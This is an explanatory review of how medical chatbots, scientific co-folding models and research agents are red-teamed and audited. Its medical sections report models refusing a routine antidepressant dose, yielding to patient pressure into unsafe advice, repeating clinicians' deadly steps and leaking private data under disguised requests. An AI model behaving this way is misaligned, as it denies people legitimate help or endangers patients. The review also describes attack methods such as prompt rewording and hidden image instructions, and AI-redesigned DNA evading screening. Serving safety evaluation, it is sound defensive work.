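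Pan and colleagues then tested the six best models on 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. The attacker picked one criterion that the model's first answer had met, such as sending the patient to an emergency department, and rewrote the prompt once to make the model fail it. All six models failed in more than 70% of cases. This result is harder to dismiss than the exam result, because the attacker had only one attempt and the model had to write advice instead of answering multiple-choice questions.

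### Results on newer models

By December 2026, the newest model in the DAS study was 18 months old, so the study's figures don't describe the models that patients use now. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including some from later in 2025, on 690 difficult clinical scenarios. GPT-5 averaged 0.979 out of 1 and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973, but Claude Opus 4.1 scored zero on at least one scenario, while GPT-5's lowest score was 0.53. Red teams care more about the lowest score than the average because one missed emergency can outweigh hundreds of good answers.

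These averages warrant some caution. The researchers work for John Snow Labs, a healthcare AI company, and GPT-5, one of the models tested, did the initial grading. People reviewed only about 10% of the answers, though these included all the high-risk ones.

Language models also score highly in simulated conversations with ordinary patients. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), the strongest agents met the standard for clinical safety in 97% to 99% of conversations, and the weakest in 56%. Agents built on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus and Sonnet models rarely invented clinical information.

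Models do much worse when the patient argues. *MedPRESS* (2026) simulated patients who spent five turns pressing for approval of something unsafe.

| Stage of the conversation | Answers that agreed to something unsafe |
|---|---|
| First question | 5.9% |
| Patient cites personal experience | 58.5% |
| Patient says that other people do it | 39.0% |
| Patient cites outside evidence | 73.4% |
| Patient challenges the model directly | 75.7% |

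In the middle stage, 46.3% of the answers were noncommittal, so the drop there was not a real recovery. Comparing the first and last rows is more informative than comparing MedPRESS with PatientAgentBench, because those two differ in their models, scenarios and grading. Within MedPRESS, the same models usually gave safe advice at first and then withdrew it.

Doctors can have a similar effect on a model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) gave 21 models a clinician's reasoning that contained harmful next steps. GPT-5, set to a high level of reasoning, repeated 59.3% of the steps that could cause mild harm and 25.9% of those that could cause death.

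### From failure under attack to danger in use

A headline such as "94% of answers fail" invites the conclusion that a model is dangerous to patients. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The counted failures are real errors.
2. The errors are serious enough to hurt someone.
3. The conditions that caused them also arise in ordinary use.
4. The model fails about as often under those conditions when nobody is attacking it.
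5. Nobody catches the error in time.

If any of these is false, a high failure rate under attack can go with very little harm. The premises also suggest how to estimate the harm:

harmful failures = N × c × f × s × u.

Here N is the number of conversations, c the share in which the condition arises, f the share of those in which the model fails, s the share of failures that are serious, and u the share that nobody catches.

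Suppose that in 1 of every 500 conversations, a patient insists that a pharmacist has approved a double dose, and that the model fails in 70% of these cases. In a million conversations, this situation arises 2,000 times and the model fails 1,400 times, so the failure rate across all conversations is 0.14%. If a tenth of the failures are serious and pharmacists catch 80% of those, 28 serious errors reach patients.

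The answer depends as much on how common the condition is as on how well the model resists it:

| How often the condition arises | Failures per million if the model fails 70% of the time | Failures per million if it fails 7% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 conversations | 14,000 | 1,400 |
| 1 in 500 | 1,400 | 140 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 14 | 1.4 |

Red-team reports usually give only the rate at which a model fails in a tested situation, not how often that situation occurs. Estimating how often it occurs requires reading a large random sample of real conversations. If a hospital reads 500 and finds no patient who claims a pharmacist's approval, such claims could still appear in up to 0.6% of conversations, by the rule of three. At that rate, a model that fails in 70% of those cases would fail 4,200 times per million conversations.

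A model also makes mistakes when nobody is pressuring it. If it errs in 0.5% of the other 998,000 conversations, there will be 4,990 more failures. Halving the failure rate under pressure would prevent 700 failures, while cutting the ordinary error rate from 0.5% to 0.4% would prevent 998. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 24 AI systems on a benchmark of doctors' requests for specialist advice. Without any attack, the systems' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. A red team can easily overlook omissions if it is trying to make a model say something dangerous.

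### Are the questions too artificial?

Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 studies and judged that only 11 used scenarios that could plausibly arise in a clinic. They recorded an earlier version of the DAS study as a multiple-choice test and classed it as implausible because it was designed to mislead the model. They think stress tests and realistic tests measure different things, and that medicine needs both.

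The objection is strong against the exam part of DAS. Reversing the question was the most effective single change, with an average failure rate of 60%. If one of five options was right, the model had to list the other four, and DAS marked a list of three as wrong. A model that makes this mistake may be bad at following the form of a question but still be able to identify the treatment the patient needs.

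Other changes in DAS are much closer to clinical practice, where patients add irrelevant details, doctors mention what a colleague thinks, and someone occasionally mistypes a laboratory value. A rare combination of these could take many thousands of conversations to appear in realistic tests, so it makes sense to create it deliberately. If the artificial test reveals a weakness, a sample of real conversations is still needed to establish how much it matters.

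### Can automated graders be trusted?

Models graded most of the answers in these studies, and a bad grader could mark acceptable answers as failures. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites earlier work in which absolute scores from different language models showed almost no agreement. The grader in DAS had the much narrower task of checking whether an answer had broken one particular criterion. On a sample of 197 items, it matched the doctors' verdict 95.9% of the time. Grading errors are therefore unlikely to explain a failure rate above 70% on the open-ended cases.

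Graders can also miss failures. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted a single error in each of many medical answers and graded both versions against the same list of criteria. Most commonly, the two versions received identical scores. On HealthBench, the original had only about a 60% chance of scoring higher than the version with the error, counting ties as half. Random scoring would give 50%. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors that the criteria caught least often, although clinicians agreed that such errors could change a patient's treatment.

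The criteria missed errors mainly because their writers hadn't anticipated them. A program that checked each claim against search results flagged about 78% of a sample of these missed errors. But it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, some of which may have contained real errors. When clinicians reviewed the automated scores, Feier and colleagues found that the grader gave too much credit to unsafe answers that sounded empathetic, including some about suicidal thoughts and chest pain.

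A program can reliably check whether an answer still tells the patient to call an ambulance, but a good overall score from a program is poor evidence that the answer contains no dangerous error. The open-ended failure rate in DAS may therefore understate how often new errors appeared, because an answer that still met the targeted criterion but gained a wrong dose would have passed.

### Do patients behave like attackers?

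The attacker reads the model's answer, chooses among six kinds of distortion and makes up to five attempts to cause a wrong diagnosis. Patients don't do this, so the risk to someone who asks once is closer to the failure rate per attempt. In the example with 2,000 risky conversations, a rate of 69% over five attempts would give 1,380 failures, while a rate of 21% for a single attempt would give 420. Even the lower figure may be too high, because the attacker chooses its wording to cause an error.

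However, some patients do persist, and MedPRESS suggests that persistence alone can produce unsafe agreement. Its patients used familiar arguments, such as personal experience and what other people do, and the rate still rose above 75%. A large service also has so many users that some will use, by chance, wording that a red team had to search for.

The objection fails when there is a real attacker. If someone hides instructions in a medical image to change a model's reading, that person decides how often the condition arises and can keep trying until something works. The relevant failure rate is then the rate under attack, which a test with only five attempts may underestimate.

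A headline failure rate that mixes mild and deadly errors can also mislead. Like GPT-5, 14 of the 21 models given a clinician's harmful plan repeated fewer steps as the possible harm increased, so the combined rate would overstate how often these models repeat deadly steps. But 25.9% is still a high rate for steps that could kill a patient, and doctors sometimes write down wrong plans.

### Whether the repairs last

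Evidence that red teams find failures is much stronger than evidence that developers then fix them permanently. The review *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* lists red teaming as a way to reduce false statements and cites the Stanford exercise as an example, but that exercise measured errors and did not test a repair. GPT-4o's higher error rate (20.4%, compared with GPT-4's 16.5%) does not show that a repair failed, because the paper came out six months after the retest and OpenAI may not have seen the prompts.

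The simplest fix is to instruct the model to behave safely. Pan and colleagues gave 15 models 81 requests that would break privacy rules if the model complied, and the models leaked private information in 86% of cases. Adding an instruction to follow privacy law reduced this to 67%. When the attacker then disguised the requests, even the most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 4, leaked in 73% of the scenarios. Similar instructions also brought only limited and inconsistent improvements in the MedGuard tests.

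A stronger result comes from the study of clinicians' harmful plans, in which models repeated 32.1% of potentially deadly steps without a mitigation and 5.3% with it. For 10 of the 21 models, keeping only the steps that appeared in most of the model's repeated answers would have removed every deadly step. This filtering could work well in practice because nobody has to predict the error. It would not catch a mistake that a model makes consistently, and a drop measured on one set of models does not show that the method will work on their successors.

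To show that a repair lasts, a developer would need to rerun the original prompts, try new ones from testers who have not seen the repair, and repeat both after every update. Suppose a chatbot failed on 100 prompts. After a repair, it passes 95 of them but only 40 of 100 new prompts about the same weakness, so the developer has mostly taught it the old prompts. The retest also needs harmless questions, because a repair can make a model refuse to answer them. In the Stanford exercise, GPT-4 declined to give the dose of a common antidepressant for a 92-year-old woman.

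Cost is a weak reason to skip automated attacks. Pan and colleagues put the cost of attacking a model on 100 exam questions at about $8 to $12. Doctors' time to check the results costs far more, so a hospital could run the attacks after each update and have doctors review only the new failures and a random sample of the passes.

Some failures are easier to contain outside the model. If a red team finds ten ways to get a chatbot to approve a tenfold overdose, the developer can train against all ten and still miss an eleventh. A fixed dose limit in the hospital's prescribing software would block the order however the chatbot was prompted, and would keep working when the developer replaces the model. It could not protect a patient at home who already has the tablets and follows the chatbot's advice, so for that use the model itself has to reject the overdose, however it is prompted.

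## Adversarial tests of scientific models

When a red team attacks a medical chatbot, doctors have to judge the answers. Testers of a scientific model can sometimes use a law of nature instead. They change an input whose effect is known from physics, then check whether the prediction changes as it should. For example, a model that predicts the boiling point of water should give a lower temperature for a mountain top than for a beach. If it gives 100 °C for both, it has learned a common fact about water but not how boiling depends on pressure, a flaw that a benchmark made up only of coastal towns would miss.

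### Destroying a binding site

Most drugs work by binding to a protein, and chemists who want to improve a drug need to know its position and orientation there, called its pose. Co-folding models, the best known of which is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, predict the protein's shape and the drug's pose together from the protein's amino acid sequence and the drug's chemical structure. Chemists usually count a predicted pose as correct if the root-mean-square distance between its atoms and their measured positions is within 2 ångströms (Å). For comparison, a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.

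*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. The researchers started with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids in CDK2's binding pocket help hold it. The researchers tried three ways of changing the 11 amino acids that touch ATP, and simulated the forces between the atoms to estimate how often ATP would stay in each pocket.

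| Pocket | New amino acids | Time ATP stays bound in the simulation | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 61% | All four models find the pose |
| Stripped | Glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | All four keep ATP in place |
| Blocked | Phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0% | Some poses shift, but two models keep ATP entirely inside |
| Reversed | Amino acids of opposite size and polarity | 0% | ATP stays in the original site |

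The stripped pocket is a weaker test than it seems, because ATP can still bind to the protein's backbone and so would not clearly have to leave. ATP clearly should not stay in the blocked and reversed pockets. Several predictions for these two pockets even had atoms of ATP and the protein overlapping, which is physically impossible.

CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so they might have memorized that complex. But three of the four models also predicted nearly the same pose in the original pocket and all three altered ones for MEK1 bound to an inhibitor, a structure that none of the models had trained on.

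Masters and colleagues also altered the small molecule. They added methyl groups one at a time to glucose, which removes the hydrogen bonds that hold it in its protein. In their simulation, unaltered glucose stayed bound 91% of the time, compared with 81% with one methyl group and 6% with two. Boltz-1 still placed the sugar close to its original site after all the methyl groups had been added. Chai-1 moved it out after the first. Masters and colleagues describe this as the expected response, but glucose with one methyl group usually stayed bound in their simulation, so Chai-1 moved it too early.

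### Confidence in an impossible complex

A co-folding model predicts a position for every atom in its input, so the predicted structure cannot show that a molecule does not bind. Only the confidence score can indicate doubt. AlphaFold 3 gives each atom of the small molecule a confidence score from 0 to 100, and users generally treat scores above 70 as high.

To test whether confidence scores could identify these failures, Masters and colleagues repeated the three changes with AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes from a standard test set. Before the changes, 78% of complexes with a confidence above 80 had the correct pose. Afterwards, 42% to 52% still had the original pose, depending on the type of change. This share varied little with the confidence score, so a stricter threshold would not have removed the problem. Some of these poses may be right, since a few stripped pockets could still hold their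 molecule, and the researchers did not simulate all 285 complexes.

One likely cause is that most of the models search databases for similar sequences and known structures before predicting a structure. Changing 11 amino acids in a protein of about 300 hardly affects what the search finds, so much of the model's input stays the same.

The model learns its confidence score by estimating its own accuracy on known structures, in which the small molecule is nearly always bound. At best, the score therefore estimates how likely the pose is to be right if the molecule binds. It can help a chemist choose between poses, but it cannot guard against molecules that don't bind.

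### Mutating whole proteins

*Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) tested predictions of a protein's overall shape, or fold. The researchers replaced 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70% of the amino acids in each of 200 proteins released after AlphaFold 3's training cutoff. They chose replacements that should do the most damage, such as a large polar amino acid in place of a small water-repelling one, and concentrated them near the middle of the sequence, which is more likely to form the protein's core. They then compared each new prediction with the model's original one using the TM-score, which is 1 for identical structures and usually at least 0.5 for the same fold.

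With 40% of the amino acids replaced, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the original fold for single-chain proteins. It also kept the fold of more than 40% of multi-chain complexes, although the contacts between chains changed with far fewer replacements. Its average confidence was 0.73 with 5% replaced and 0.62 with 20%, still above the usual cutoff of 0.6. With 10% of the amino acids deleted instead, most single-chain proteins kept their predicted fold, but average confidence fell to 0.48, low enough to flag a problem.

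Nobody made these mutant proteins, so their true shapes are unknown. Natural proteins can share a fold even when most of their amino acids differ, but natural selection has removed the changes that would have destroyed the fold. Feldman and colleagues chose changes that natural selection would probably have removed. They also tested 15 proteins known to switch between folds, mutating the regions that control the switch, and AlphaFold 3's predictions again mostly stayed the same.

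ESMFold, which predicts structure from a single sequence without searching for related ones, was much more sensitive. Its predictions for single-chain proteins changed sharply between 20% and 40% replacement. This contrast suggests that the search for related sequences contributes to AlphaFold 3's insensitivity. Greater sensitivity doesn't make ESMFold the better model, because it is less accurate on ordinary proteins and the new shapes it predicts may also be wrong.

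Comparisons with experiments support the same conclusion. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared predictions from AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, with measured changes in structure. Both models had limited accuracy, particularly for single mutations that strongly disrupt the protein.

*What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) found signs of both learned physics and memorisation in Boltz-2, using a sampling method that estimates how often the model would produce each shape, including very rare ones. Chignolin, a tiny designed protein, is unfolded about 45% of the time in experiments, but Boltz-2 left the folded shape only 0.0025% of the time. Boltz-2 did respond correctly when a second drug was added to p38α, a protein with two pockets. The second drug took the first drug's pocket, and the first moved to the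 other pocket in 99.99% of predictions. The training data included similar arrangements, so this could be partly memorisation. Stronger evidence of learned physics came from EF-Tu, a bacterial protein, for which Boltz-2 produced a half-open shape that was not in its training data. One of two physics-based energy calculations supported that shape.

### A test on unpublished structures

Adversarial tests use proteins that a chemist would rarely study. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, instead tested the models on an ordinary drug project. Their laboratory had been developing inhibitors of Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. It had unpublished X-ray structures of 551 molecules bound to Mac1, 489 of them clear enough to use. These structures could not have been in the models'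 training data.

AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each predicted about 70% of the poses correctly, and Boltz-2 predicted 53%. DOCK3.7, a conventional docking program that fits molecules into a fixed protein structure using approximate physics, got 40% right. The models that had failed to respond to a destroyed pocket were much better than DOCK3.7 at placing real molecules in an intact pocket.

The models did poorly when a molecule changed the protein's shape. In 20 of the structures, a loop of Mac1 had swung open by about 8 Å. AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these openings, so its true success rate on them is probably below 14%. It also predicted only 4 of the 19 cases in which the protein's backbone had twisted, and predicted eight twists that had not occurred. It often placed the molecule correctly even when it got the protein's shape wrong.

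AlphaFold 3's confidence score was useful for judging poses in this test, separating correct from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.76, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers then tried to distinguish molecules that bind from those that don't. For three other proteins, they used molecules that docking had suggested and laboratories had tested. The table gives the AUC for each method.

| Protein | Docking score | Boltz-2's predicted potency | AlphaFold 3's confidence |
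|---|---|---|---|
| σ₂ receptor | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | About 0.71 | About 0.71 | 0.46 |

AlphaFold 3's confidence was close to useless for this task, as expected from the adversarial tests. For example, if 50 of 1,000 candidates bind, and a model gives high confidence to 60% of the binders and 50% of the rest, then 30 of the 505 high-confidence molecules bind. That is 6%, hardly better than the 5% from choosing at random. Docking may have had an advantage here because it had been used to select the molecules.

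Boltz-2 predicts potency with a separate module. Its predictions for 202 Mac1 molecules had a correlation of 0.6 with the measurements, but they were typically off by a factor of about 15, mostly because they overestimated potency. Predicting the average potency for every molecule would have been off by a factor of about 5. A simple linear correction reduced the error to a factor of about 3.5, but required measurements from the same series of molecules.

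### How both results can be true

A model can be useful to chemists improving a drug without having learned which forces hold a molecule in a protein's binding pocket. These chemists try hundreds of variants on one unchanged protein, and most of the variants bind, so the model can do well by learning that molecules with a certain ring usually sit in a certain corner of the pocket. The adversarial tests create cases in which that familiar pose should no longer occur, and the model still predicts it.

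This explanation implies that accuracy should fall for unfamiliar complexes. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) found such a fall in all four models it tested on 2,600 complexes released after the training data ended. When the training data contained a similar complex, copying the position of that complex's molecule was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 3's placement. The copying method had an advantage, though, because it used the true structure to choose which complex to copy. About three quarters of the molecules in the newer complexes bound much like one in the training data, so testing a model on recent structures does not ensure that they are new to it.

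Kim and colleagues, however, found no meaningful link between accuracy and similarity to the training molecules. They compared chemical structures, while Škrinjar and colleagues compared how the molecules sit in their pockets and showed that molecules with quite different structures can bind in much the same way. The pocket itself was also not new, because up to 326 of the laboratory's earlier Mac1 molecules were already public. A model's applicability domain, the range of inputs on which it has proved reliable, therefore depends on the pocket and the pose as well as the molecule.

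The results support some uses of co-folding models much better than others:

| Question | Most relevant result | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|
| How does a known binder sit in a well-studied pocket? | About 70% correct on Mac1 | Plan new variants, and confirm important poses by experiment |
| Which variant is most potent? | Correlation of 0.6 for Boltz-2 | Rank variants after calibration on measured ones |
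| Does a new molecule bind at all? | AlphaFold 3's confidence was near chance | Use other scores to choose candidates, then test them |
| Will a mutation stop a drug from binding? | Poses survived the destruction of the pocket | Do not treat an unchanged pose as evidence |
| Does the drug change the protein's shape? | None of 20 openings predicted | Measure the structure |

Some protein design programs adjust a sequence until a model like AlphaFold predicts the desired structure. If the prediction hardly responds to harmful changes, the program gets little information about which changes to avoid. Feldman and colleagues suggest comparing AlphaFold 3's prediction with ESMFold's. Disagreement is a reason to re-examine the design, though the protein may not fold even if the models agree.

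### Adding a check based on physics

A second co-folding model is a poor check on the first. On the Mac1 structures, AlphaFold 3's errors had a correlation of 0.72 with Chai-1's and 0.45 with docking's. Docking is less accurate on its own, but its predictions are more likely to differ from AlphaFold 3's when AlphaFold 3 is wrong.

Physics-based docking programs can also correct some wrong predictions. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* (Zhang, Friesner and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Boltz-1 on 253 complexes of GPCRs, a large family of drug targets. The model's top-ranked pose was within 2.5 Å of the true pose in only 37% of cases. Docking programs then found a correct pose for 45 of 84 failures in which the model had placed the molecule in the right pocket.

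The 54% rescue rate is optimistic for someone who doesn't know the true structure, because Zhang and colleagues used the true structures to pick the 84 cases and counted a rescue if any of the program's first five suggestions was right. They also left out 55 cases in which Boltz had chosen the wrong pocket. Some of the team work for Schrödinger, which sells the docking software. Confidence scores helped here too, since more than 75% of poses were correct when one of Boltz's scores was above 0.95. That cutoff does not carry over to other models. Škrinjar and colleagues found that the best cutoff for a similar score was 0.75 for Chai-1 and 0.99 for Protenix.

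A simpler check is whether any atoms are too close together. In the benchmark by Škrinjar and colleagues, 23.4% of predictions failed. A modified version of Boltz-1 avoids most such overlaps by steering the atoms apart while it builds the structure, but it was no better at finding the correct pose. The steering makes structures more usable, but it also removes a warning sign, because a wrong pose without overlapping atoms can go unnoticed.

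### Testing for misuse

All these tests check for errors, and a model passes by answering correctly. A misuse test instead checks whether a system refuses to help someone who wants to cause harm. Greater accuracy does not prevent misuse and can make it worse, since a correct answer to a dangerous request is more dangerous than a wrong one. The results also need different handling, because publishing a wrong pose warns other users, but publishing a successful request for hazardous help could show people how to repeat it.

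Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that propose and criticise research hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the system on 1,200 hazardous research goals across 40 topics, and on about 2,000 safe goals, which would reveal if it refused everything. Co-Scientist passed all the checks, which the researchers called preliminary. By the rule of three, no failures in 1,200 attempts suggests a failure rate below 0.25% for similar requests, but this figure does not apply to someone who keeps rewording a request until it works.

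Before Google offered the system to individual researchers, it also commissioned independent tests for misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), the developers used the findings to build classifiers that flag unethical research goals and reduce unsafe output. The announcement gives no failure rates from before or after the classifiers were added, so outsiders cannot tell how much they helped.

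Such safeguards are not standard in research agents. *SciTrace* (2026) reports that AI-scientist systems without dedicated protection rejected fewer than 15% of adversarial requests. Those systems ran on older language models and received different requests, so the figure is not directly comparable with Google's. *SciTrace* also found that filters that check one message at a time work poorly when a risk builds up over several steps, so testing single requests is not enough for an agent that works on a project for hours.

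Safeguards can also sit outside the AI system, at the companies that make DNA to order. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* describes a Microsoft-led exercise in which Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues found that some order-screening tools did not reliably detect AI-redesigned sequences of concern. They then worked with the tools' developers on patches that raised average detection of the most likely threats to 97%.

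## Audits of models, claims and institutions

Tests such as the one on DNA-order screening protect people only if someone acts on the results, so an audit should specify in advance who will act and on what grounds. It needs criteria that the auditors set before the audit begins, evidence they can inspect, enough independence to report bad news, and a consequence if the system fails. If a clinic learns that its skin-cancer model finds 87% of cancers, nobody can say whether the model passed unless the auditors had set a criterion. Even if it failed, the clinic could keep using it unchanged if failure had no consequence.

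An auditor can examine a model's behaviour, a published claim or the organisation that uses the model, and the same product can pass one audit and fail another. Suppose a company reports that its skin model finds 90% of cancers. An auditor checking the claim recounts the company's test results and also gets 90%. Another auditor tries the model on new photographs and finds that it misses many cancers on dark skin, which the company's test hardly included. A third audits the clinic and finds that nurses had reported three missed cancers, but nobody was assigned to read the reports. Retraining the model would not fix the reporting problem. The re-analysis of A-Lab's materials was an audit of a claim and led to a published correction.

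### The medical algorithmic audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for auditing a medical model, adapted from a framework for organisations to review their own AI. Both use failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering technique for listing what could go wrong before it does. Developers and hospitals can both use the procedure, but only developers can change the model, so hospitals are limited to changing how and where they use it.

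Liu and colleagues count any inaccurate output as an error. They also count a correct answer reached for a bad reason, such as a skin cancer diagnosis based on the surgeon's pen marks around a mole, because the model will probably fail when the marks are absent. A failure mode is a tendency to fail under particular conditions. The example below uses invented numbers to follow one failure mode, missed cancers on darker skin, through the whole procedure.

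The auditors first define the scope by writing down what the model is for, what good it should do and which outcomes should never occur. In this case, family doctors photograph a suspicious mark and the model recommends either an urgent referral or none. The clinic hopes for earlier treatment and fewer needless referrals, and the model must never miss an obvious melanoma. If the developer describes the product as suitable for all adults but tested it almost entirely on light-skinned ones, the auditors know to check how it performs on darker skin.

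Next the auditors map the possible failures, including those that start before the model runs (a dim room, an old phone camera) and those that follow from its answer (a patient who hears that the mark is harmless and doesn't come back). They score each failure from 1 to 4 for severity, likelihood and the difficulty of detecting it in time, then multiply the scores to get a risk priority number, which they use to rank the failures.

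| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Without detection | With detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer on dark skin rated harmless | 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Harmless mole referred | 2 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph too blurred to use | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The detection score gives higher priority to failures that are hard to notice. A dermatologist will soon recognise the harmless mole, but nobody re-examines a patient who has gone home reassured. The scores are subjective, and their product serves only to decide which risk to examine first. Liu and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of safety or using it to set a threshold for acceptable risk.

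The auditors then collect records and arrange access to the model. Developers rarely hand over code, but Liu and colleagues think auditors can get most of the benefit of having it by submitting their own cases and reading the outputs. They give the training images a low priority, since a model can make almost no errors on its training data and still do badly in use. A description of those images is more useful because it can show which patients are underrepresented.

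### From missed cases to a cause

In the error analysis, the auditors look at all the model's errors together and compare them with cases it got right. Suppose the test photographs include 200 cancers and the model misses 26. Eight of the 26 are on dark skin, although only 20 of the 200 cancers are, and many of the missed ones are on the soles of the feet or under nails. The auditors therefore test the model's performance in subgroups by skin tone and by place on the body.

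| Cancers missed | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Soles, palms and nails | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Elsewhere | 11 of 170 | 1 of 10 |
| All | 18 of 180 (10%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

The gap in the bottom row seems to come from where the cancers grow rather than from an inability to recognize cancer on dark skin. The rows above it show that the model does equally badly on soles, palms and nails in both groups, but a larger share of dark-skinned patients' cancers grow there. More training photographs of dark-skinned arms and backs would probably help little, while photographs of soles and nails from patients of any skin tone might help a lot.

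These subgroup results rest on small numbers. If a model finds 12 of 20 cancers on dark skin, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. If it found 60 of 100, the range would narrow to about 50% to 70%. Auditors who test 20 subgroups also have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level when no real difference exists, assuming the tests are independent. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a subgroup result as a lead to confirm in a larger sample.

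Auditors can also test altered inputs, for example by photographing the same mole with and without pen marks. After the tests, they agree on what to do. The developer can retrain the model, move its threshold or narrow its intended use. The clinic can add human review, limit the model to some patients or stop using it. Here the clinic could send everyone with a mark on a sole, palm or nail straight to a dermatologist. Those sites accounted for 14 of the 26 missed cancers, and the clinic can make this change without waiting for a new version of the model. The auditors finish by setting a date for the next audit.

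### What auditors have found

Oakden-Rayner, Palmer and colleagues (2022) published a full example alongside the audit procedure. They audited a model that some of them had built to detect hip fractures on X-rays. Its AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists, and it was 0.980 on images from a hospital in another country. These results made the model ready by the usual standard of a research paper.

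The audit found several reasons not to deploy the model yet. *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, 2022) reports that the model found a smaller share of fractures at the cut-off the researchers had set in advance. AUC could not reveal this because it depends only on the order of the scores. When all the scores drop together at a new hospital, their order stays the same, but more fractures fall below the cut-off. The model also made more errors on bones deformed by other diseases and missed a fracture that Liu and colleagues call extremely obvious. A hospital can correct the cut-off with a sample of its own X-rays, but it has no similar fix for a model that sometimes misses fractures any radiologist would see, so a person has to keep reading the images.

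The hip-fracture team left detection out of its risk scores because clinicians could not easily have detected most of the failures, so nearly all would have scored the same on it. This is worrying because it means the existing workflow offered little protection.

Real models have also failed on darker skin. In 2022, researchers led by Roxana Daneshjou at Stanford University tested three skin models on 656 photographs with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, and all three did worse on dark skin. Further training on the varied photographs closed the gap. Dermatologists who judged the photographs by eye were also less accurate on dark skin, so an auditor who had used their opinions as the right answers, as many test sets do, would have underestimated the problem.

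### The records an audit needs

Auditors who arrive after a failure depend on what the clinic saved at the time. For each case they need six items.

| Missing record | What the auditors cannot establish |
|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the model in use was the one that someone had tested |
| Input | Whether the photograph was too poor to judge, and whether the model repeats the error on it |
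| Output | Whether the model missed the cancer or the doctor overruled a correct warning |
| Confidence | Whether a different threshold would have sent the case to a dermatologist |
| Human decision | How often doctors correct the model, and how often it misleads them |
| Outcome | Whether the answer was wrong |

Subgroup tests need more than these six. A clinic could produce the table of missed cancers above only if it recorded skin tone and location on the body. Scientific claims need an equivalent record of raw measurements, which A-Lab's critics didn't have.

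The outcome is usually the hardest record to get, because clinics seldom confirm the diagnosis of patients they send home. Suppose 10,000 people have a mark checked and 100 have cancer. The model flags 80 of the cancers and 900 harmless marks, and the clinic takes biopsies only from flagged patients. The clinic will record only the 80 cancers the model flagged, so the model's sensitivity will appear to be 100% when it is actually 80%. Calling back 1,000 of the 9,020 unflagged patients at random would find only about two of the 20 missed cancers. Matching the clinic's records to a cancer registry a year or two later would find most of the 20. Where confirmed diagnoses are unavailable, Liu and colleagues suggest using adverse-event registers and user feedback, and they advise auditors to state the limits of such evidence plainly.

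### Criteria and their legal force

Auditors can write their own criteria, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did, or take them from a regulator. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Under the draft, a company defines the question and the model's role in answering it, then rates the risk by how far the decision depends on the model and how much harm a wrong decision would do. It plans tests to match the risk, runs them, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and judges whether the model is adequate for that role. A model that alone decides which trial patients may skip overnight monitoring would need much stronger evidence than one that supplements a laboratory test. The draft does not cover drug discovery, including models that only propose molecules. FDA guidance is advice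 rather than law, but a company that ignores it risks having the agency reject its evidence.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the FDA was still considering in November 2026 whether AI in medical devices needs a new framework. The FDA also has no authority over hospital AI that doesn't meet the definition of a medical device. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the agency to keep its current methods and opposes monitoring requirements that don't account for a product's actual risk.

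The European Union's AI Act classifies most AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval as high-risk. The makers of such AI must manage risks, control the quality of their data, document the system, build in automatic logs and make human oversight possible. Breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices only from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028, and a month later it proposed that medical device law cover most of them instead. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model in December 2026 therefore cannot assume that anyone has checked it against the act's requirements.

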